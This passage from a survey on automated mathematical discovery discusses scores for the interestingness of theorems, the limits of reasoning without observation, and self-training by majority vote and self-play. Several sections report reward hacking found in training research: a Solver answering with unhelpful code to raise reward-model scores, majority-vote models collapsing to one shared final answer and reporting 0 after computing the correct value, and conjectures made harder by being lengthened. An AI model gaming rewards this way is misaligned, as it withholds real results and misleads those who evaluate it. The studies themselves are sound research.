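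### Hand-written scores

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary set theory and number theory by changing and combining old concepts to form new ones. Lenat wrote 243 rules of thumb to guide it, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues. AM reached the concept of prime numbers this way. In a 1984 paper, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed part of this success to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another definition that made mathematical sense, so the choice of language had already narrowed the search.

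In 2000, Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described their program HR, which builds concepts with a small set of production rules. Applying such rules three times leads from multiplication to the primes. "There is a z with x × z = y" defines "x divides y", counting the possible values of x gives the number of divisors of y, and fixing that number at 2 gives the primes. HR scores its concepts because the rules also produce ones that almost nobody has a use for, such as the numbers with exactly 11 divisors, the first of which is 1,024.

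Tsoukalas and colleagues reimplemented five of HR's scores. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of construction steps, so the primes, which take three steps here, score 1/3. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept, which is 0.4 for the primes among the numbers from 1 to 10. Parsimony is higher for concepts with fewer inputs, and novelty is based on comparing a concept's examples with those of other concepts. Productivity measures how often later steps build on the concept. A program can compute most of these scores as soon as it has defined a concept, but it can measure productivity only after it has taken more steps.

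### Reuse, proof length and compression

Counting how often later proofs cite a theorem is the simplest measure of its usefulness inside a formal system, but it ignores how much work each citation saves. For example, a lemma with a one-step proof could be cited thousands of times and save almost no work.

Another measure is the ratio of proof length to statement length, which Dong and Ma used to filter STP's conjectures. It is high when a short statement captures the result of a long proof. Barkeshli and colleagues call this ratio efficiency and calculate it from the shortest possible proof, because otherwise padding a proof would raise the score. No program can find the shortest proof of every theorem, so in practice a system would use the shortest one it could find. A theorem's score could then fall when the system found a shorter proof.

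Compression depends on how often a lemma is reused and on the lengths of its proof, statement and citation. Suppose a lemma has a 40-step proof and takes 5 symbols to state and 2 to cite. Without the lemma, every proof that needs the result repeats the 40 steps. If each step or symbol counts as one unit, storing the lemma adds 45 units to the library once, and each use adds 2 more.

| Times used | Length without the lemma | Length with the lemma | Saving |
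| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 47 | −7 |
| 2 | 80 | 49 | 31 |
| 10 | 400 | 65 | 335 |

A lemma this long reduces the total length of the proofs from its second use onward. The ratio of proof length to statement length is 40/5 = 8 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a lemma that no proof needs from one that shortens ten proofs.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) gives counterexamples to using any of these measures alone. A routine calculation can have a short statement and a very long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Restating a known fact in a better form adds nothing new, but it can shorten many proofs.

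Scores of this kind do help automated provers. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, used them on Flyspeck, the formal proof of Hales's theorem about packing spheres. Flyspeck had about 23,000 named theorems. Its proofs contained 1.7 billion elementary steps, which yielded about 159 million intermediate statements after exact duplicates were removed. Kaliszyk and Urban estimated how useful these unnamed statements would be and added the best ones, up to millions of them, to the pool that automated provers could draw on. Together with a learned filter for choosing relevant statements, this significantly improved the provers' results on new theorems. Earlier experiments had found that people repeatedly proved some strong lemmas without naming them. So the theorems people choose to name aren't the best set for a machine, although in this case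 the machine was still choosing from proofs that people had written.

### Human mathematics as the compressible part

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose that compression also explains human taste in mathematics. They argue that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part of formal mathematics that nested definitions and lemmas can drastically shorten.

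The model starts from the way we write numbers. Writing 999,999 with only strokes takes 999,999 symbols. If we add five abbreviations, for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, no number below a million takes more than 54 symbols: nine strokes and nine of each abbreviation. So few abbreviations can shorten numbers this much because the order of the strokes doesn't matter.

When order does matter, abbreviations help much less. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand letters that use only a and b. To write each in at most ten symbols, we would need about 10³⁰ abbreviations. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of abbreviations grows polynomially with the length of such strings, the hardest ones shorten only by a constant factor. Formal proofs are strings in which order matters, so we might expect them to resist compression too.

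To see which model fits human mathematics, the researchers measured about 464,000 entries in the October 2025 version of mathlib. An entry's depth is the number of layers of definitions and theorems beneath it. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in its source code, and its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols after every reference is replaced with its full contents. At depths from 0 to about 300, the median wrapped length mostly stayed between 50 and 120 tokens, while the unwrapped length roughly doubled with every layer. The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Abbreviations for powers of ten behave similarly, since each is defined as ten of the previous one, so the definitions stay equally short while the numbers grow tenfold at each step.

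The measurements show that mathlib is highly compressible, but they don't include a sample of dull formal mathematics for comparison. For that comparison, Aksenov and colleagues rely on a theoretical argument about long, arbitrary formulas of propositional logic that are false whichever of their variables are true. Computer scientists believe that a proof that such a formula is always false typically has to be exponentially long, whatever lemmas it uses.

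Plenty of mathematics is both compressible and dull. An earlier section used a chain of ten lemmas to prove P(1,024) from P(0). Each layer doubled the chain's reach, as in mathlib, yet P could have been any property. Compressibility may therefore exclude much of formal mathematics without identifying which of the remaining theorems people would want.

Aksenov and colleagues suggest two scores that an exploring agent could use. The first divides an entry's unwrapped length by its wrapped length, and the second divides the wrapped length of its proof by the wrapped length of its statement. Both can be high for results of little interest. For example, Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal scores high on the first because it takes 8 tokens but unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, since the definitions it mentions rest on many others.

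The researchers themselves point out another weakness in the ratio of proof length to statement length. The statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols can be short even when k is enormous, but its proof within the system must have at least about √k symbols. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is around 10⁵⁰ symbols. There is one such theorem for every k, so a system scored on this ratio could keep raising its score with larger values of k until the proofs became too long for it to produce.

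To correct for this, they propose adapting PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In their version, a walker usually moves from a theorem to one of the results it depends on, but sometimes jumps to a random entry, favoring those with high compression scores. A theorem's new score is the share of time the walker spends there. A lemma therefore scores well if many high-scoring theorems depend on it, while a theorem that few others depend on gets few visits beyond the random jumps that land on it. The researchers haven't yet tested any of these scores against human judgments of interest.

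### Compression in AI-written proofs

AI systems that write formal proofs compress them less than people do. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI's library and 143,000 from mathlib. For each proof, a program expanded all the intermediate claims and calculated how much shorter the proof could become by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them. The table gives the share of this possible saving that the original proofs achieved. Automation here means tactics that write long stretches of a proof by themselves. These stretches contain many repetitions that an author can't name.

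| Source of the proofs | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| AI-written proof about sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The AI-written proofs also contain many intermediate claims that don't shorten the proofs. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are longer with their claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib and 26% in the human research projects. Nearly all of the extra length comes from claims that a proof uses only once, like the lemma in the first row of the earlier table.

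A proof checker accepts both repetitive and compact proofs, so a reward based only on whether a proof passes does not train a model to make its proofs more compact. Mathlib's contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them, which may explain part of the gap.

But Aryal's measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses the more valuable general lemmas that apply to many different cases. Exact repetition within a proof also matters little, since removing all of it would halve only about 2% of mathlib's proofs. Aryal also compared how whole projects reuse their own lemmas, and the difference between OpenAI's library and mathlib was not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that AI-written proofs are untidy, but weak evidence that the systems that wrote them are bad at finding useful lemmas.

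### Evolving a score in Fermat

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program search for a score instead of choosing one by hand. In Fermat, an agent starts from a few definitions and applies nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures. These rules are much like HR's. The agent passes its conjectures to the automated prover Z3. A scoring program rates everything the agent has built so far, and the agent works mainly from what scores highly.

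The search method, EvoAbstract, improves the scoring programs by a kind of evolution. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes short programs that compute a score from features such as a concept's examples, construction steps and links to other concepts. Each program then guides the agent through several 60-second runs, and the language model writes variations on the programs that lead to the most rewards. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of code for later programs to call. Without this last step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier system.

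The agent gets a reward when it reaches an item on a fixed list. The number theory list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The researchers compiled a list of 67 for a finite field with 27 elements, which is a small number system with its own addition and multiplication. The table shows the average number of listed items the agent found per run.

| Scoring method | Starting from zero, "the next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
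| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o's programs, without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially when the agent started from basic arithmetic, where it reached powers and prime numbers. When it started from almost nothing, it found addition, multiplication and divisibility. Adding a step that reused code didn't improve the final result in two of the three settings. The best average was only 24 of the 180 entries on the list, or 13%, and the agent had particular trouble with the listed conjectures. Some of the best programs also scored equality far too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

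The evolved programs use only information from inside Fermat, so a closed system could run them. But a closed system couldn't have evolved them the same way, because the reward came from a list of things that people already valued. GPT-4o-mini had also learned from human text, though GPT-4o's programs did little better than random choice without feedback from the list. The experiment shows that an internal score can lead towards human mathematics once someone has tuned it for that purpose, but not whether a system would find such a score without the list.

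### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff's study measures directly how well internal scores match mathematicians' choices. It covers 237,115 hand-written theorems in mathlib and uses three records of what people consider important:

- Marked: the contributors who wrote the file list the theorem among its main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four lists kept alongside mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
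- Named: its description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The records overlap very little. For any two of them, at most 10% of the theorems that appear in either one appear in both.

Gangloff then computed features of each theorem. A program can compute some of them as soon as it has the statement and the proof. These include features of the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions, how low a probability a language model assigns it, and how much it differs from earlier results. They also include features of the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields.

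The remaining features depend on later use. They include the number of later theorems that use the result, the number of subfields those theorems come from, the result's PageRank, and its compression saving. Gangloff's formula for the saving doesn't subtract the length of the citations, so the lemma in the worked example would score 355 for ten uses instead of 335.

Gangloff converted each feature's measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, then scored the theorem with a weighted sum of those percentiles. Gangloff used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated the theorems people had singled out from the rest, then tested the weights on files not used to fit them.

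The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later use, all features | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length over statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
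| All features known at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features known at proof time plus language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Later use is the weakest predictor in every column, even though it combines several features. Adding it to the features known at proof time changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. We can therefore largely predict which theorems people will single out before anyone has used them.

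These numbers are less impressive for someone who wants a short list. With an AUROC of 0.78, in a subfield with 10,000 ordinary theorems, about 2,200 of them would on average rank above a singled-out theorem.

### How far the weights agree

People single out theorems for different purposes, so each record could have needed very different weights. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three, along with a small adjustment for each. For the marked theorems, the shared weights alone reach an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 with the adjustment. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, they keep

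(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of the signal. For the listed and named theorems, they keep 99% and 98%. Giving algebra, topology and other subfields their own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors of research papers did show stable tastes of their own, but these were small.

The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. They also favour theorems that differ from earlier ones and state their assumptions explicitly. They penalise statements to which a language model assigns low probability and theorems that closely resemble the results used to prove them.

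Some of this carries over to other libraries. Using only the five features the libraries share, mathlib's weights predict which Metamath theorems appear on the list of 100 famous theorems with an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.778 for Metamath's own weights. But mathlib's weights do worse than guessing at identifying theorems whose names don't come from a person, with an AUROC of 0.416. Many of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, so people evidently also name results for reasons that have little to do with depth.

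The 32-billion-weight language model in the table rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, without being given the theorem's name. When given the proof as well, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its lead on listed theorems to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. The model probably wasn't just recalling the theorems, because in a separate test on research papers it did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones. A model trained on human text therefore has information about reputation that a closed system lacks, but in mathlib this gives it only a modest advantage.

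### What this means for a system without human judges

A system that ranked its theorems by later use would agree with mathematicians in only about 58 to 63% of comparisons. One likely reason is that this ranking favors tools, while people often single out the results that the tools were meant to prove. The main theorem of a file may have no later uses. Later use also depends on what mathlib's contributors chose to add next, and a recent theorem has had little time to be cited.

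Internal usefulness can still be a good guide to building a library. The lemmas that helped GPT-5 in Ota and colleagues' experiment were useful whether or not a mathematician would have noticed them. But a system guided only by internal usefulness could build an excellent set of tools and be unable to tell which of its results to report.

A closed system could compute other scores, though. The length of the longest chain of earlier results beats later use in every column, and measuring it requires no human judgment. Most other features known at proof time are also available inside a formal system, except for a few that rely on language models or on mathlib's division into subfields. The weights are harder to obtain, because Gangloff fitted them to human choices. A closed system would need either someone to supply them, which would be a small but important contact with the real world, or an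 internal reason to prefer deep results to shallow ones.

Even with the weights, the scores might fail on a machine's own theorems. The study used only theorems that somebody had thought worth adding to mathlib, so the hardest part of the selection was already done. A closed system would have to choose from the vast number of statements that nobody would bother to write down. If it also used the score as a reward, it could produce long chains of pointless results, as MINIMO did when it made conjectures harder by making them longer.

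Gangloff ran a test closer to this situation. For each of 1,467 singled-out results, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations. The features ranked the real result first in 62% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. But almost all of this success came from the text before the result in its file, which had been written to lead up to it. Without that text, the features picked the real result in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice, and this small advantage didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of variant. A system like STP has to choose between close variants like these when it generates millions of conjectures.

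The order is reversed for definitions. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 as main definitions. Later use predicts these choices with an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.609 for the features known at the start and 0.549 for the language model. This makes sense because people introduce a definition for what it lets them say and prove. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. A closed system could do the same, so internal usefulness may be a better guide to concepts than to theorems.

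The study provides little evidence about mathematics that is useful for describing the world. Its records come from people who build formal libraries and write mostly pure mathematics, and no physicist or engineer helped choose the theorems. Gangloff acknowledges that the choices also depend on fame, teaching needs and documentation habits. The shared weights may reflect something general about good theorems, or only what people with similar training have learned to value.

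### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for an agent that makes mathematical discoveries by itself. The table adds an assessment of whether a closed system could check each criterion without an outside judge.

| | Criterion | Can the system check it by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It works in an open-ended language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts | Yes, although people choose the language |
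| 2 | It produces proofs that someone or something can verify | Yes, if the proofs are formal |
| 3 | It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows | Yes, approximately |
| 4 | It proposes new theorems and proves them | Yes |
| 5 | It proposes new definitions | Yes |
| 6 | It selects a few of its results as especially interesting | It can select, but not confirm that it chose well |
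| 7 | It gives reasons for its selection | Yes, if an internal measure such as compression counts as a reason |
| 8 | It produces a research programme, which takes a sense of what is within reach and the taste to judge it | Only what is within reach |
| 9 | Independent criteria, including human evaluation, support its choices | No |
| 10 | It runs in a closed loop and makes new discoveries in every round, without limit | It can count results, but not confirm that they are discoveries |

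The ninth criterion needs an outside judge by definition, and the sixth, eighth and tenth need one in practice. An agent could select the theorems that compress its library most and give that compression as its reason. It would meet the sixth and seventh criteria by its own standard, and if the theorems were dull, only an independent test could show it.

The tenth criterion is the hardest to judge from inside a formal system. The theorems stating that a system has no short proof of 0 = 1 could supply a new result for every value of k, each harder to prove than the last, without any of them being something mathematicians wanted to know. Barkeshli and colleagues' "acid test" for an agent is whether it keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs, and they knew of no system that had passed it.

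## Truth-seeking goals outside formal proof

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms. Most other truth-seeking goals, such as learning how light behaves or which drug works, have no such checker, and neither do some questions in mathematics.

### Questions the axioms leave open

Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that certain formal systems leave some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that such a statement is undecided only relative to a particular system. Another system can prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom.

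The continuum hypothesis is the best-known undecided statement in set theory. Georg Cantor showed that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, although both are infinite. The hypothesis is that no collection has a size in between. Gödel proved in 1937 that it is consistent with the standard axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, so the axioms can't disprove it. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either. His method, forcing, expands the universe of sets by adding a new object, as Wikipedia's *Generic extension* explains.

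If these axioms are consistent, a closed system that searched for a proof or disproof of the hypothesis from them would therefore never find one. If one agent added the hypothesis as an axiom and another added its negation, a checker would accept both agents' proofs.

Gödel still thought that the hypothesis was a proper mathematical problem with a solution. *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025) links this to his objectivism about sets and concepts, roughly the view that there are facts about them to discover. Muñoz Pérez (2024) notes in *Phenomenology and independence* that others think the independence proofs already settle the matter. If so, an AI system would have nothing more to find.

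Gödel proposed looking for new axioms, which mathematicians could accept either because they follow from the concept of a set or because of their consequences. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he imagined axioms "so abundant in their verifiable consequences", and so powerful for solving problems, that mathematicians would have to accept them much as physicists accept a well-established theory. By verifiable consequences he meant theorems that people can also prove without the new axiom, but with more difficulty. His example was number theory, where mathematicians often prove theorems using the real numbers and later confirm them by elementary methods.

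A closed system could apply much of this second test. It could take theorems it had already proved, prove them again with a candidate axiom and count the steps saved, which is the compression measure from the previous section. It couldn't rely on that count alone, because every statement can be proved in a few lines from the axiom 0 = 1. It would also have to check the candidate's consequences against what it could establish without that axiom, and it could reject 0 = 1 as soon as it derived 2 + 2 = 5. A subtler contradiction might take far longer to appear, and Gödel also proved that a consistent set of axioms of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

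Even this test cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, because adding the hypothesis to the standard axioms yields exactly the same theorems about whole numbers as adding its negation. Every result of a computation is a fact about whole numbers, so no computation could count in favour of either. Stronger axioms, which state that certain enormous sets exist, have new consequences for whole numbers and settle many other open statements, but the standard axioms of this kind leave the continuum hypothesis undecided. An agent would have to choose on other grounds, such as which axiom gives the more elegant theory of infinite sets. That choice would require the kind of taste described in the previous section as hard to define from inside.

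### Matters of fact

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume distinguished relations of ideas from matters of fact. Pythagoras's theorem is a relation of ideas. We can establish it by thought alone, and it would hold even if there were no triangles in nature. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is about a matter of fact. We can deny it without contradicting ourselves, so logic alone can't show that it is true.

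Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and the second compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. If both predicted it equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

A calculation based on Newton's theory of gravity shows starlight bending by about 0.87 arcseconds as it passes close to the Sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while Einstein's theory gives 1.75. A closed system could develop the mathematics of both theories and calculate both angles. If it starts with odds of 1 to 4 on Einstein's theory (a probability of 20%) and then proves a million theorems, its odds should stay at 1 to 4, because even the theorems it didn't expect were no more surprising under one theory of gravity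 than under the other.

In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and reported that the starlight was deflected by about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds. Suppose, for illustration, that such a result has a probability of 0.6 if Einstein's theory of gravity is right and 0.03 if Newton's is.

| What the system learns | Probability if Einstein is right, divided by probability if Newton is | Odds on Einstein afterwards |
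| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 4 |
| A million theorems | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| The eclipse measurement | 0.6 / 0.03 = 20 | 5 to 1 |

The measurement raises the probability of Einstein's theory from 20% to 83%. More theorems couldn't have done this, however many the system proved.

A closed system could start with a preference for simple theories, and that preference might happen to favour the right one. But the preference would be part of the prior odds, and nothing inside the system could show whether it was a good guide to the physical world. The argument also assumes that the system is completely closed. A program that could time its own calculations, for instance, would not be, because it would have a crude measurement of the computer it ran on.

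### What reasoning can do with old data

Reasoning is much more powerful when the system already has some data. By the 1880s astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory predicted this amount. The calculation gave people good reason to think the theory was more likely to be true, without any new observation, because it showed how well the theory fitted an old one.

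A closed system with the astronomers' tables could in principle have made the same calculation. It would then also have had some reason to expect starlight to bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which nobody had measured. So a system can learn about new phenomena by thinking about old data, as long as the data favour one theory over its rivals. If the rival theories fit all the data equally well, the data don't change the odds the system gave each theory beforehand.

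Language models are in this position on an enormous scale, because human writing contains the results of countless observations. Schaul asks readers to imagine what knowledge a circle of philosophers could have produced by now if they had deliberated undisturbed for millennia. They could have gone very far in mathematics and worked out many consequences of what they knew at the start. But if they began in Socrates' Athens, they would have had no measurements of Mercury precise enough to reveal the 43 arcseconds.

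### Programs, games and simulators

Several kinds of automatic feedback fall between formal proof checking and observation of the physical world. They differ in which questions they can settle and in how facts about that world get into them.

| Source of feedback | What it settles | How physical facts get in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | Whether a theorem follows from the axioms | They don't |
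| Running a program | What the program does with a given input | Through programs and tests that people wrote for practical purposes |
| Board game | Who wins under the rules | They don't |
| Physics simulator | What happens in the simulator | Through the laws and measured constants that its designers entered |
| Instruments | What happened in the world, within the error of the measurement | Directly |

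Running code gives very reliable answers, but only about the code. Zhao and colleagues' models learned to predict what a short program returns, which is a relation of ideas even though a physical machine does the calculation. A test suite for an airline's booking software contains more information about the world, because somebody had to know how airlines work to write it. A model that learns to pass those tests may learn something about airlines, but only what the programmers put into the tests. If they misunderstood a rule, the model will learn their mistake.

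Suppose a programmer writes a simulator in which objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared and there is no air. An agent that drops a stone and a feather from a height of 20 metres will find that both take 2.02 seconds to land. It can confirm this a million times, but on Earth the feather would take longer because air slows it. The simulator would give the same results whether or not real air slowed feathers, so its results are not evidence on that question.

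The agent has still learned something true about the Earth, because 9.8 came from people's measurements. If a simulator's laws are accurate, running it can also reveal things nobody had worked out before, such as how a storm will develop or how a bridge will fail. The computer works out the consequences of earlier measurements, much as Einstein did for Mercury. But someone has to compare the simulator with a real storm or bridge to find out whether its laws are accurate enough.

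### Rewarding agreement

For many questions, no program can check the answer. Researchers have tried replacing the checker with the model's own most common answer, as in R-Zero. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each model write 64 answers to each question and rewarded those that matched the most common one. They trained the models on the test questions without using the true answers. The table shows average accuracy, before and after training, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

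| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The mathematics gains were large, and the models did more than learn to repeat their original majority answers. On one set of problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training. The gains in science were much smaller, and the model specialised in mathematics got slightly worse.

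Surprisingly, this works even on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. Early in training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. For example, suppose the true answer is 5 and the model answers 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The most common answer, 3, is wrong, so two answers wrongly earn a reward. The other six are also wrong and rightly earn nothing, so six of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues argue that this makes the rewards more reliable than the most common answers.

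But in this example training makes only the two 3s more probable, so most rewards can be correct without the model moving towards the truth. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, its accuracy was 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the third. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for reasons other than the difficulty of the mathematics, such as rambling until it runs out of space. After training, its answers to the easiest problems were 73% shorter and its accuracy on them was 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, and the researchers conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about the task to begin with.

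### When agreement stops tracking truth

Majority voting amplifies a model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. On a question with two possible answers, the majority of 65 independent attempts is right about 95% of the time if each attempt has a 0.6 probability of being right, but only about 5% of the time if that probability is 0.4. Training on the majority answer then makes the model more likely to give that answer in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a reward of this kind, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not the answer is true.

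Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues followed this process for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers, and its accuracy peaked at roughly double the starting level. On the hardest collection, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its rewards rose during the collapse because identical answers always agree.

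In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science questions by majority vote had to work out how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every attempt at each question ended in 0, so every attempt matched the majority and earned the full reward. Training had taught the model not to report results it could still work out.

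Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify with true answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, instead of updating them as the model changed.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how strongly the original model's answers agreed.

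Stopping at the peak requires a little outside contact. The other two remedies can work without true answers, but they rely on what the original model already got right. Fixed answers keep a model from drifting but don't correct its mistakes. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and checking answers with an outside tool can reverse this.

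More votes wouldn't solve the problem either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority answer into two parts. One part comes from limited sampling and shrinks with more samples. The other remains even with unlimited samples, because the model's most common answer may be wrong, and in general nobody can detect this without outside supervision. This is the same difficulty as with starlight. A model that is confidently right and one that is confidently wrong produce the same pattern of votes, so we can't tell from the votes which one we have.

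### Language Self-Play

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no single answer that a model's attempts could agree on. For these, a model can learn from a judge's scores. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave one model two roles in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. The Challenger writes instructions, and the Solver carries them out. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the Solver's responses. The Solver is rewarded for high scores, and the Challenger is rewarded for writing instructions that lead to low ones.

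In some runs this game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, which earned high scores even when the code was clearly unhelpful. The researchers then had a fixed copy of the original model also rate each exchange from 0 to 7, giving one point for each of seven qualities, such as a clear instruction or a useful response. With this change, both roles benefited from good exchanges, and training could continue more or less indefinitely.

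The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. Wins, ties and losses count separately, so a model no better than the original would win about a third of the time.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a set of existing instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the added rating | 40.1% |
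| Self-play with the added rating | 40.6% |
| Existing instructions, then self-play without the added rating | 40.0% |
| Existing instructions, then self-play with the added rating | 43.1% |

Self-play therefore did about as well as training on existing instructions, and adding it after that training brought a modest further gain. On one set of open-ended questions, the share of wins rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but the model got worse at a set of typical chatbot requests, perhaps because the Challenger wrote unusually orderly instructions. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, also reports improvements on mathematics and coding tests.

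"Data-free" here means only that the model wrote its own instructions, just as "zero data" had a narrow meaning for Zhao and colleagues. The reward model, the starting model and the judge had all learned from people. The result is good evidence that a model can practise without new human instructions, but not that it can judge itself without human preferences.

One published example shows how little this practice improves factual accuracy. The Challenger asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres, and the Solver wrote that the pressure there is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. Nothing in the game measures pressure, so a reward model that gives high scores to confident, well-organised answers could easily reward this one. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that without verifiable rewards, the method is limited by the quality of the reward model's judgments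 and by human knowledge of the physical world. They hope that AI systems with bodies will eventually collect their own data.

### Does mathematics improve reasoning elsewhere?

Practice on mathematics might produce reasoning skills that help in other fields, even if a checker can't reward truth there. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks. The training method made a large difference. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-14B to imitate a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained another on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

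The second version did better outside mathematics. Its score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA and from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test. The imitating version did almost as well on GPQA, at 55.9%, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and it lost most of its ability to answer questions about a passage in conversation.

Later work shows that this result depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights using the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems.

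| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
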